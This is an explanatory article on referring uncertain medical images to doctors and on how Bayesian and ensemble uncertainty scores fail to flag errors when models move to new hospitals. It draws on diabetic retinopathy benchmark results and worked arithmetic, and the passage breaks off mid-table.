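# Uncertainty-based referral in medical imaging when hospitals, scanners and patients change

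## How uncertainty-based referral works and what changes at a new site

Uncertainty-based referral divides the reading of medical images between a computer model and a doctor. The model classifies every image and gives each answer an uncertainty score. Images with a high score are referred to a human expert, while the model's answer stands for the rest, called the retained cases. Researchers have tried this on retinal photographs, chest X-rays, tissue slides, skin lesions and MRI scans. The appeal is a lighter workload for specialists, who are few. Most images in a screening programme are normal, so a model that makes most of its mistakes where its uncertainty is high could read most of the images and leave the risky ones to specialists. Machine learning researchers study the same approach as selective prediction or classification with a reject option, and trace it back to work by Chow in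 1957.

Developers usually train and test a model on images from one source, the home site. A hospital that later installs the model is a new site, with different scanners, procedures and patients. Models often make more errors there. The additional errors matter less if referral catches them, which depends on how well the uncertainty score still separates wrong answers from right ones.

### From image to referral

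*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual referral pipeline. The model takes an image and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. The software computes the uncertainty score from these probabilities and compares it with a fixed referral threshold. Images that score above the threshold go to a medical expert, while the model's diagnosis is accepted without further review for those that score below it.

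No one reviews the retained cases, so a wrong answer with low uncertainty goes straight into the patient's record. Such an answer is a confident error, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls a silent failure.

The referral rate is the share of cases sent to the expert. Most published experiments fix this rate. The researchers rank a complete test set by uncertainty, remove a fixed share, for example the most uncertain 20%, and count the errors in the rest. A clinic receives its images one at a time and cannot rank a patient against people who have yet to arrive, so it refers cases whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. At the original site, the two methods are equivalent because the developers can choose the threshold that yields the rate they want. At a new site, the same threshold can yield a different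 rate.

### Where the uncertainty score comes from

An ordinary classification network ends in a softmax layer, which turns raw scores into class probabilities that add up to one. The highest of these probabilities, the softmax confidence, is the simplest available measure of uncertainty. It is based on a single setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many other settings would have fitted the training images about as well but might give a different answer for the next image, and a single network's softmax confidence does not measure that disagreement.

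A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. The distribution favours weights that fit the training images well, and the prediction is an average over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate or imitate it, mostly in one of three ways.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this training can count as approximate Bayesian inference. Monte Carlo dropout therefore keeps dropout on at prediction time, passes the same image through the network many times, and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty.

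A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities, and their disagreement indicates uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a simple alternative to Bayesian approaches.

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a width, and treats the weights as independent. Training adjusts the means and widths so that networks with weights drawn from these curves fit the data, while a penalty keeps the curves close to a distribution chosen in advance. The independence assumption is crude, but it makes the computation feasible.

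All three methods produce a set of sampled networks, and hence a set of probabilities for each image. The usual summary is predictive entropy. Entropy measures how spread out probabilities are: with two classes it is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when each has probability 0.5. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and it splits into two parts:

H( E[p(y | x, θ)] ) = E[ H( p(y | x, θ) ) ] + I(y; θ)

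Here x is the image, y the diagnosis, θ the weights, H the entropy, and E the average over the sampled networks. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. It represents aleatoric uncertainty, which *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes as noise in the data, such as measurement error or ambiguous labels, that more data would not remove. The last term, the mutual information between diagnosis and weights, grows as the networks disagree more. It represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model.

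If every sampled network gives a probability of 0.5 for disease, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it expected entropy. If half the networks give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but only 0.08 bits are expected entropy and 0.92 are mutual information. If all the networks give 0.99, the total falls to 0.08 bits, whether or not the patient has the disease. Band and colleagues rank cases by total uncertainty because noise and lack of knowledge can each lead to a wrong diagnosis.

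### The early promise

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) made the case for referral in medical imaging in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. They trained on 35,126 images from a public Kaggle competition and tested on another 53,576, about 73% of them free of the disease. One network learned to detect mild or worse retinopathy and another to detect moderate or worse. They ran each image through the network 100 times with dropout switched on, then used the mean of the 100 outputs as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. This took less than a fifth of a second per image.

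For mild disease, accuracy was about 87% over all test images. Referring the most uncertain 20% raised it to at least 90% on the rest, while random referral did not change it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a diseased image receives a higher disease score than a healthy one, also rose. With 30% of images referred, it went from 0.889 to 0.918 for mild disease and from 0.927 to 0.956 for moderate disease. Using softmax confidence instead to refer up to about 30% of images gave worse results than random referral for mild disease, although plain softmax was usable with a different network that a competition entrant had built.

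Leibig and colleagues then applied the same networks to Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 retinal images. With 30% of images referred, AUC rose from 0.936 to 0.968 for mild disease and from 0.955 to 0.978 for the more severe grades. They concluded that their networks were robust to the change of dataset. However, the networks did better on Messidor than on the original dataset, so the experiment did not test how referral performs when errors increase. Messidor also has its own grading scale, without a grade for moderate disease, which may have made the more severe grades easier to tell apart from the rest.

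In the same study, however, the researchers also tested the networks on some 49,000 everyday photographs, and the uncertainty scores overlapped heavily with those for Kaggle's retinal images. Messidor images had the lowest average uncertainty of the three groups. Leibig and colleagues warned that sensitivity to unfamiliar images depends on the diagnostic task. Band and colleagues later found that most models trained on American retinal images lost AUC on Indian ones as more cases went to the expert.

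Few developers would now use the networks from the 2017 study, but the pattern it found still appears with current ones. In a triage simulation with a vision transformer, *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports an accuracy of 92.4% without referral, 95.1% with 10% referred and 98.2% with 20% referred.

### What can differ at a new site

A real shift is a difference between datasets that comes from actual hospitals, devices or populations, rather than from noise or blur that a researcher adds with software. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) classified these differences by which link changes in the chain from the patient's anatomy to the image and the diagnosis.

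In an acquisition shift, a different scanner, camera, staining or imaging protocol changes how the same anatomy looks in the image. Castro and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a prostate cancer model developed on research images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used in hospitals with conventional 1.5-tesla machines.

A population shift is a change in who the patients are, or in how common and severe their disease is. In the prostate example, the research patients are mostly young, while the clinic's patients are older and their prostates differ in size and appearance. In principle, a correct rule for reading the images remains correct for the older men, but Castro and colleagues add that nothing guarantees how the model will behave on kinds of anatomy missing from its training data. They also warn that when scanner and age change together, the model may have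 learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer.

Castro and colleagues list a change in disease frequency separately, as prevalence shift. The change can be very large. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports 36 malignant masses among 78 test cases at Duke University, 27 among 103 at Emory University, and 447 among 449 in a third collection, iCAD. Such a change can alter the error rate even when the model and the appearance of the disease stay the same. A model that misses 20% of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones has an error rate of 6.5% where 10% of patients have the disease and 11% where 40% do. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which is based on a challenge on early oesophageal cancer, a change in frequency requires attention to the calibration of the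 probabilities, the rule that turns scores into decisions, and the way developers assess performance. A referral threshold is one such decision rule, so it also needs attention when disease frequency changes.

The disease itself may look different, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. In an experiment that fits this description, Band and colleagues trained models on retinas with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on severe cases, some of which show bleeding into the gel of the eye, a sign specific to advanced disease. A new illness can have a similar effect. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a disease that first appears during a pandemic. An older model for lung images would have no category for it.

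Grading can also differ between sites. Two centres in an international project may follow different grading scales, or one may employ senior radiologists and the other trainees, so the same image would receive different labels. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except regrading some of the images. Some of the new errors are then disagreements between doctors, and referral may miss them because there is no reason to expect the model's uncertainty to be high on those images.

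Real hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once, and correcting for one difference can make the effects of another worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, note that a light correction of the model's outputs is often enough when disease frequency changes, but can badly damage calibration if the scanner is the real cause. They also found that a change of scanner may barely show in the outputs. On mammograms, with 250 examinations, a test that compared model outputs detected 25% of the acquisition shifts, while tests on image features detected at least 80%, unless the feature extractor was an untrained network. A shift that doesn't affect the outputs may be harmless, but most uncertainty scores are derived from those outputs, so a hospital that monitors only its referral rate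 could easily miss the change.

### The arithmetic of retained errors

All these shifts reach the patient through one formula, which follows from the definition of a conditional probability:

retained error rate = overall error rate × share of errors retained ÷ share of cases retained

The ratio of the two shares measures what referral contributes. Random referral removes errors and correct answers in equal proportion, so the ratio is 1 and the error rate among retained cases equals the overall rate. A useful score brings the ratio below 1. If the ratio is above 1, the model was right more often on the cases sent to the expert than on those it retained, and the automated part of the service is less accurate than it would be without referral.

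In an invented example, a model reads 1,000 images at its original site and gets 100 wrong. Referring the 200 most uncertain images catches 60 of the errors and leaves 40 among the other 800. At a new site, the model gets 150 wrong, and the 200 most uncertain images include only 45 of those errors.

| Invented example, 1,000 images each | Errors | Images referred | Errors caught | Errors left | Retained error rate |
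|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home site | 100 | 200 | 60 | 40 of 800 | 5.0% |
| New site, random referral | 150 | 200 | 30 | 120 of 800 | 15.0% |
| New site, same referral rate | 150 | 200 | 45 | 105 of 800 | 13.1% |
| New site, home threshold | 150 | 80 | 20 | 130 of 920 | 14.1% |

The retained error rate rose from 5% to 13.1% because the model made more errors at the new site and its uncertainty scores ranked them less well. If referral had still caught 60% of the errors, the rate would have been 0.15 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5%. The additional errors therefore account for 2.5 percentage points of the rise, and the poorer ranking for the other 5.6. A validation study that reports only the model's accuracy at the new hospital would miss the effect of the poorer ranking.

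The last row keeps the home threshold instead of the home referral rate. Uncertainty scores are lower at the new site in this example, so only 80 images are referred, including 20 that the model got wrong. The retained error rate is close to that of random referral, but staff would see an apparent improvement because experts would read less than half as many images as at home. Resetting the threshold on local images would bring the workload back to 200 images and the retained error rate to 13.1%, but it would not fix how the scores rank the images.

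The formula can also estimate, from published figures, the share of errors that referral caught. In the 2017 result for mild retinopathy, with 20% of cases referred, accuracy rose from about 87% on all cases to at least 90% on those kept. Referral therefore caught at least about 38% of the errors, roughly twice what random referral would catch. The same calculation gives about 81% for the skin-lesion simulation at the same referral rate.

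To judge a system as a whole, Traub and colleagues prefer to divide the number of errors among retained cases by the number of all cases, including the referred ones. They call the result generalized risk. It is the chance that a patient who enters the system leaves with an undetected wrong answer. In the invented example, it is 4% at home, 10.5% at the new site with the same referral rate, and 13% there with the home threshold.

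### Summing up a whole curve

Comparing methods at a single referral rate can unfairly favor one of them. Researchers therefore plot the retained error rate against coverage, the share of cases retained, and report the area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes AURC as the average of the retained error rates at evenly spaced coverages. A lower AURC is better. Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the confidence ranking, because these errors count at almost every coverage, including those where very few cases are retained and each error raises the rate more. Among 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. It adds about twice as much when generalized risk replaces the retained error rate.

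AURC depends on the order of the scores and the number of errors, but not on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. AURC can therefore improve while calibration worsens, as it did in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026). The study compared an average of two small vision transformers with the better single network on 917 images of cervical cells. Accuracy did not differ significantly. Averaging halved AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and raised the share of cases that could be retained without error from 18.3% to 72.8%. But calibration error was larger, at 0.0339 against 0.0247, and the averaged model missed 14 abnormal cells where the single network missed 10. All the images came from one collection in which nearly three quarters of the cells are abnormal, whereas most cells in a screening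 population are normal, so the study does not show whether the gain in ranking would hold at a new site.

Overall accuracy on the cases a model keeps can hide which errors remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a test on gastrointestinal images under a change in resolution. Accuracy rose from 68.3% on all cases to 85.2% on the quarter where the model was most confident, but most of the gain came from normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter, and the other three quarters of the cases went to the expert.

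## Why uncertainty may not rise where errors do

The case for Bayesian referral at a new site rests on three premises. First, many settings of a network's weights fit the training images equally well but can give different answers on unfamiliar images. Second, networks sampled from these settings should therefore disagree on unfamiliar images. Third, their disagreement should mark the images that the model gets wrong. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes the first two premises as a common motivation for using Bayesian methods when the data change. Referral also needs the third, and both the second and the third can fail.

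### Networks that agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble of five or ten networks samples only a few of the possible weight settings. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the members as samples from different peaks of the posterior, the distribution over weights after training, which lets them differ more than samples around a single peak. But the members share an architecture, a training set and a training procedure. If one visual cue predicts the diagnosis in almost every training image, they may all learn it. When that cue is misleading at a new hospital, they make the same mistake, and their mutual information stays near zero.

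*Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) identifies highly correlated errors as the worst case for an ensemble. A standard formula shows why. Suppose that the outputs of M networks have errors with variance σ² and that any two of these errors have correlation δ. Then:

variance of the averaged error = σ² × (1 + (M − 1)δ) ÷ M

expected spread among the networks = σ² × (1 − δ)

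When five networks make independent errors (δ = 0), averaging their predictions cuts the error variance to a fifth. At δ = 0.9, 92% of the variance remains, and the spread among the networks is a tenth of what it is at δ = 0. The ensemble's errors are then almost as large as a single network's, but its networks disagree little.

Izmailov and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that ten pixels revealed the correct digit in training but not in testing. A single fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, reached 88.70% accuracy on the test images, and an ensemble of ten reached 88.73%. The log-likelihood, which scores the probability given to the correct answer, was −0.527 for both. Averaging normally raises this score when the networks' predictions differ, so the equal scores suggest that the ten networks gave nearly the same predictions. The false cue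 reduced accuracy more in small convolutional networks, which slide shared filters across the image, but using an ensemble of ten instead of a single network raised accuracy from 48.63% to 72.99%. The experiment did not test referral, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors could have been caught by disagreement between the networks.

Training the members of an ensemble to disagree can be counterproductive, even though researchers usually credit the robustness of ensembles to diversity among their members (*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, 2022). *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examined roughly 600 ensembles and found this for modern classifiers when diversity was put ahead of the members' own performance. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) attributes the problem to the penalties used to encourage diversity, which act on all predictions,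 including correct ones, and so can make the individual networks worse.

Exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee that sampled networks will disagree on unfamiliar images, so approximating it more closely than ensembles do may not solve the problem. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) examines networks of infinite width, where exact inference is possible because the network becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs for any two images are correlated, and the process is uncertain about an image that the kernel relates only weakly to the training images. D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernels of common architectures give uncertainties that do not reflect where the training data lie. An earlier version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at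 out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), reports consistent behaviour in networks of finite width.

### When a faithful posterior does harm

Following the posterior more closely can also make the predictions themselves worse. Izmailov and colleagues sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the posterior much more closely than dropout or ensembles do but needs hours on eight processors even for small networks. They averaged the predictions from the sampled weights and compared the result with ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable setting of the weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a 20-layer network sampled with HMC beat the ordinary one by more than five percentage points. But under the heaviest pixelation, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for ordinary training, a result first reported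 in a companion paper.

The explanation starts with an input that never varies. The images of handwritten digits have black corners, so the corner pixels are zero in every training image. In a fully connected network, the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight w. For a corner pixel the product is always zero, whatever the value of w, so w has no effect on how well the network fits the data. The posterior is proportional to the fit times the prior, the distribution over weights chosen before training. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

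p(all weights | data) = p(all other weights | data) × p(w)

The paper's first lemma is that training leaves w with exactly the distribution it had before, so each sampled network has a random value of w. If the corners are no longer black at test time, each network multiplies the new pixel values by these random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

The usual prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, and Izmailov and colleagues mostly used one with a standard deviation of 0.1. If 100 pixels that were black in training all take the value 1, the input to each first-layer unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100, or 1. Ordinary training avoids this shift because it sets the weights on these pixels to their most probable value, zero.

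Retinal photographs, which the study did not test, can illustrate this. If every training photograph has the same black border and a new camera leaves a grey haze there, a fully connected network sampled with HMC would multiply the haze by random weights, even though the retina looks the same as before.

Most image classifiers are convolutional, however, and the illustration does not carry over directly to them. Their filters use the same weights all over the image, so a constant border need not leave any weight undetermined. The problem arises instead when some fixed weighted sum of the pixels is constant in every small patch of the training images. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the posterior then keeps the prior along that combination of weights, while ordinary training sets the combination to zero. The proof rotates the coordinates so that the constant sum becomes a single input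 that is always zero, and the lemma then applies. Noise breaks such regularities, whereas shifting the image sideways leaves the patches mostly unchanged. Consistent with this, sampled networks in the experiments performed well under shifts and rotations but badly under noise.

HMC is rarely an option in medical imaging, and the methods in common use largely avoid the problem. A deep ensemble averages several ordinary networks, each of which has learned to ignore the unused direction. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from ordinary training, and a network that ignores a pixel still ignores it when some units are switched off. Mean-field variational inference avoids the problem only partly. It gives each weight a separate bell curve, which cannot represent a combination of several weights that varies independently of the rest, so it does not restore the prior for such a combination. A single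 dead pixel involves only one weight, and the method restores that weight's prior just as HMC does. The table gives the accuracy that Izmailov and colleagues measured for a fully connected network on handwritten digits.

| Training method | Uncorrupted | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% |
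| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% |

If every member of an ensemble ignores a feature that was constant in training, each member's probabilities stay the same when that feature changes, so the change cannot raise disagreement and prompt a referral. This is desirable if the feature is a hazy border, but dangerous if it is a sign of disease that the training images never contained. The members ignore the feature only if training penalizes large weights, as it ordinarily does. Without that penalty, the unused weights keep their random starting values.

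With HMC, disagreement between the sampled networks may rise without helping to identify errors. Izmailov and colleagues proved that when the new feature is strong enough, the class each sampled network predicts generally depends on its random weights and no longer on the rest of the image. Every image with that feature then receives nearly the same split of votes, so uncertainty is high whether the prediction is right or wrong.

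### Better priors and other replies

These results count against particular priors more than against Bayesian inference as such. Izmailov and colleagues themselves proposed a repair, the EmpCov prior, which takes the spread of the first layer's weights from the training images:

prior covariance = αΣ + εI

Here Σ is the covariance of the inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small constant that multiplies the identity matrix I. Where the training images never vary, Σ contributes nothing and the weights stay close to zero. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the new prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with changes in brightness or with fog, which shift the average pixel value, so the team proposed a second prior for those.

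EmpCov did not help either architecture in the experiment with the ten telltale pixels. Those pixels varied a great deal in training, so the prior allowed them large weights. Such a prior would also allow large weights on a false cue in a hospital's data, because a model can only use a cue that varies between patients.

*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022) presents a stronger defence, ShiftMatch, which adjusts the spatial correlations in test images to match those in the training images, without changing the trained networks. Applied to existing HMC samples, it outperformed both EmpCov and plain deep ensembles on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the photographs with artificial corruptions. Unlike those methods, it needs a batch of the corrupted images. A hospital could collect such a batch from a new scanner without labels, but it would then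 be adapting the system to the site, so the gain is only weak evidence of how an unadapted posterior would perform.

Another possible answer is to define the prior directly over functions, so that predictions become uncertain away from the training data by design. D'Angelo and Henning's findings do not rule this out, because they concern the priors that common architectures imply. However, D'Angelo and Henning also argue that generalizing well may conflict with recognizing unfamiliar inputs. A classifier has to treat a new image as similar to the training images in order to diagnose it at all, and the more it does so, the less basis there is for uncertainty.

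### New images and wrong answers

Even if a method became uncertain on every unfamiliar image, the third premise could still fail, because an image can be new without being hard to read. A sharp photograph from an unfamiliar camera may be easier to read than a blurred one from the usual camera. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize methods that treat high uncertainty as a sign that an image comes from a different source. They argue that the two are distinct, and that methods would still confuse them even with larger models or a better representation of epistemic uncertainty. They write about novelty detection, but the distinction matters just as much for referral, which aims to find errors.

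The new site in the invented example has 150 errors among 1,000 images. A perfect novelty detector would give all 1,000 the same high score, since they all come from the new scanner. Referring every image would catch every error but leave no images for the model to read. Referring only 200 would catch about 30 errors, the same as random referral, because the tied scores give no basis for choosing which images to refer.

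Unfamiliar images disrupt referral less if they raise every uncertainty score by the same amount, because the cases stay in the same order and the hospital only has to reset its threshold. The ranking gets worse when a new scanner raises some scores more than others for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, such as stronger noise in darker images.

Success at novelty detection is therefore weak evidence for referral. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding scores from single networks after training on 5,000 images or fewer. This is encouraging because medical datasets are often small, but the study used handwritten digits and everyday photographs, and the task was to detect unfamiliar images rather than misclassified ones.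 Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks were less accurate than ordinary ones when the training set was very small. With 50 digits to learn from, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and ordinary training 66.4%, but the difference disappeared with 1,000 digits.

### Calibration and ranking

Hospitals sometimes recalibrate a model on local images, which brings its probabilities closer to its actual accuracy but may not improve referral. A model with 85% accuracy that reports a confidence of 0.85 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot rank the images for referral. A model that gives 0.60 to every correct answer and 0.55 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet referring every image that scores 0.55 could remove all its errors.

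Temperature scaling is the most common method of recalibration. It divides the raw class scores by a number T, chosen on labelled images, before they enter the softmax. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference d between the higher and the lower score:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d ÷ T))

For any positive T, a larger d gives a higher confidence, so changing T does not change how images rank by confidence. For example, two images with d values of 2 and 1 have confidences of 0.88 and 0.73 when T is 1, and 0.73 and 0.62 when T is 2. Ranking by entropy gives the same referral order, because with two classes entropy falls as confidence rises. At a fixed referral rate, the same patients therefore go to the expert after recalibration. At a fixed threshold, recalibration can change how many patients are referred, but not their order.

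The argument applies to binary predictions from a single network. In an ensemble, scaling each member before averaging can change the order even with two classes. With three or more classes, the order can also change in a single network. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example in which one image has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the first has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At T = 3 the second does, 0.428 against 0.411, because only one other class scores close to its top class, while the first image has two. Rabanser and Papernot consider such swaps too rare to improve the ranking much. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks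 brought the largest improvement, but the test images came from the same source as the training images.

### The gap to an ideal referral system

Rabanser and Papernot compare a system's accuracy on the cases it retains with that of an ideal system, which uses the same classifier but retains every correct answer before any wrong one. If the classifier has overall accuracy a and the system retains a share c of the cases, the ideal accuracy on retained cases is 1 when c is at most a, and a ÷ c when c is larger. The selective-classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. In the invented example, with 80% of cases retained, the ideal accuracy is 100% at both sites, so the gap is 5 percentage points at home and 13.1 at the new site.

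Their analysis bounds the gap by a sum of five terms:

gap ≤ label noise + approximation error + ranking error + sampling error + optimization error and shift

Label noise comes from images whose correct label is uncertain even to an ideal reader. Approximation error arises when the classifier is too limited to learn the best rule, and sampling error arises because the test set is finite. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by retaining the wrong cases when the classifier and the number of retained cases are held fixed. The remaining term combines imperfect training with differences between the training and test data.

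This breakdown is more useful as a list of causes than as a measure of how much each one contributes. As printed, the formula for approximation error compares the probability that the model is right with the probability that the patient has the disease. For a clearly healthy patient, it therefore gives an error of 1 when the model is right and 0 when it raises a false alarm. Rabanser and Papernot bound the shift term by a measure of how far the two datasets differ, so a new scanner can raise the bound without adding any errors.

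The experiments are more informative about shift. Rabanser and Papernot tested artificial shifts with CIFAR-10-C, pooling 15 kinds of corruption at each level of severity. They tested a real shift with Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset of tissue images in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. They report that accuracy on retained cases fell further below the ideal as shifts grew stronger, and that the classifiers became confidently wrong. The trend with severity comes from the artificial corruptions, since Camelyon17 tests only one new hospital.

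Additional errors alone can widen the gap, as they partly did in the invented example, so a wider gap does not prove that the ranking got worse. Rabanser and Papernot also describe a more direct check on the ranking, in which they trained a small second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain usable information that the confidence scores lack. On CIFAR-100, the trained second network predicted errors much better than softmax confidence did, with or without temperature scaling, but almost no better than the ensemble did. A hospital could run the same check on local images, but it would need enough labelled cases to train the second network and test it separately.

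## Diabetic retinopathy models tested in another country

Retinal photographs allow an unusually direct test of referral at a new site, because two public collections from different countries grade diabetic retinopathy on the same scale of 0 to 4. The American collection, EyePACS, supplied the Kaggle competition images that Leibig and colleagues used in 2017. The Indian collection, APTOS, comes from a 2019 competition and has different patients and camera equipment. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues trained models on EyePACS and tested them on both collections in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019).

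The models had to separate moderate or worse retinopathy from mild or no disease. About one in five EyePACS images showed at least moderate disease. Filos and colleagues used small convolutional networks with about 2.5 million weights and trained each method nine times from different random starts. As a control, they referred images at random, which did not change accuracy or AUC. On the American images, referral by uncertainty raised both. On the Indian images, an ensemble of Monte Carlo dropout networks still did better than the other methods, but single dropout networks and mean-field variational inference deteriorated.

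These results seemed to favour ensembles, but the networks were weak. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, 2022) reports that their best AUC was 82.5% on the American images and 77.2% on the Indian ones. Larger networks have since done much better on images from both countries, and the ranking of the methods has changed.

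### The RETINA benchmark

Band and colleagues presented an extended version of the comparison, the RETINA benchmark, at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network with about ten times as many weights as the earlier networks, on the same 35,126 American images. They tested it on 42,670 American and 2,929 Indian images. The Indian images were noisier, with blur, dim backgrounds and artefacts around the edge of the retina.

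For each method, the team tried at least 32 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best AUC on separate American validation images. This mimics the situation of a developer who does not know where the model will be used. They then trained each chosen model six times from different random starts and built ensembles of three from those six. The table gives the average accuracy on the retained images.

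| Accuracy on retained images | US, 0% referred | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, 0% referred | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
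| Mean-field inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 87.8% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

Every method improved greatly with referral on images from the country where the models were trained. With half the images referred to an expert, the accuracy of Monte Carlo dropout rose from 90.9% to 97.4%. On images from India, it rose only from 86.8% to 88.1%, and referring another fifth of the images added just 0.1 percentage points.

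The dropout network misread about 387 of the 2,929 Indian photographs. Referring the most uncertain half left about 174 of these errors among the retained images, while referring half at random would have left about 193. About 55 would have remained if referral had caught the same share of errors as in the American data.

By contrast, the accuracy of mean-field variational inference in India rose by eight points when half the images went to the expert, although it was the least accurate of the six methods in both countries before referral. A developer who looked only at the American results would have chosen the dropout ensemble, which was the most accurate there at every referral rate in the table. In India, with half the images referred, the dropout ensemble's error rate on the retained images was 12.0%, compared with 6.3% for the mean-field ensemble.

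### Retained AUC and retained accuracy

Band and colleagues also computed AUC on the retained images, and here the decline is much more dramatic.

| AUC on retained images | US, 0% referred | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, 0% referred | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4% | 91.1% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% |
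| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% |
| Dropout ensemble | 92.5% | 95.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% | 86.8% | 62.3% |
| Mean-field inference | 83.3% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 85.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Without referral, AUC was higher in India than in the United States for every method. Britain's National Health Service asks automated retinopathy screening to detect at least 85% of diseased cases and to clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout models met this standard on the American images, while essentially all the methods met it on the Indian images. A hospital that checked only these results could miss the problem with referral on the Indian images. When 70% of those images went to the expert, the AUC of Monte Carlo dropout on the remaining images fell from 94.0% to 65.3%, and that of the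 ordinary network fell to 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

An invented example with 100 images shows how AUC can fall sharply while accuracy holds steady or even improves. The model calls an image diseased when its disease score is above 0.5, and the 50 images with scores nearest 0.5 go to the expert.

| Images | True state | Disease score | Model's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
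| 46 | Healthy | 0.02 | Right | Retained |
| 2 | Diseased | 0.99 | Right | Retained |
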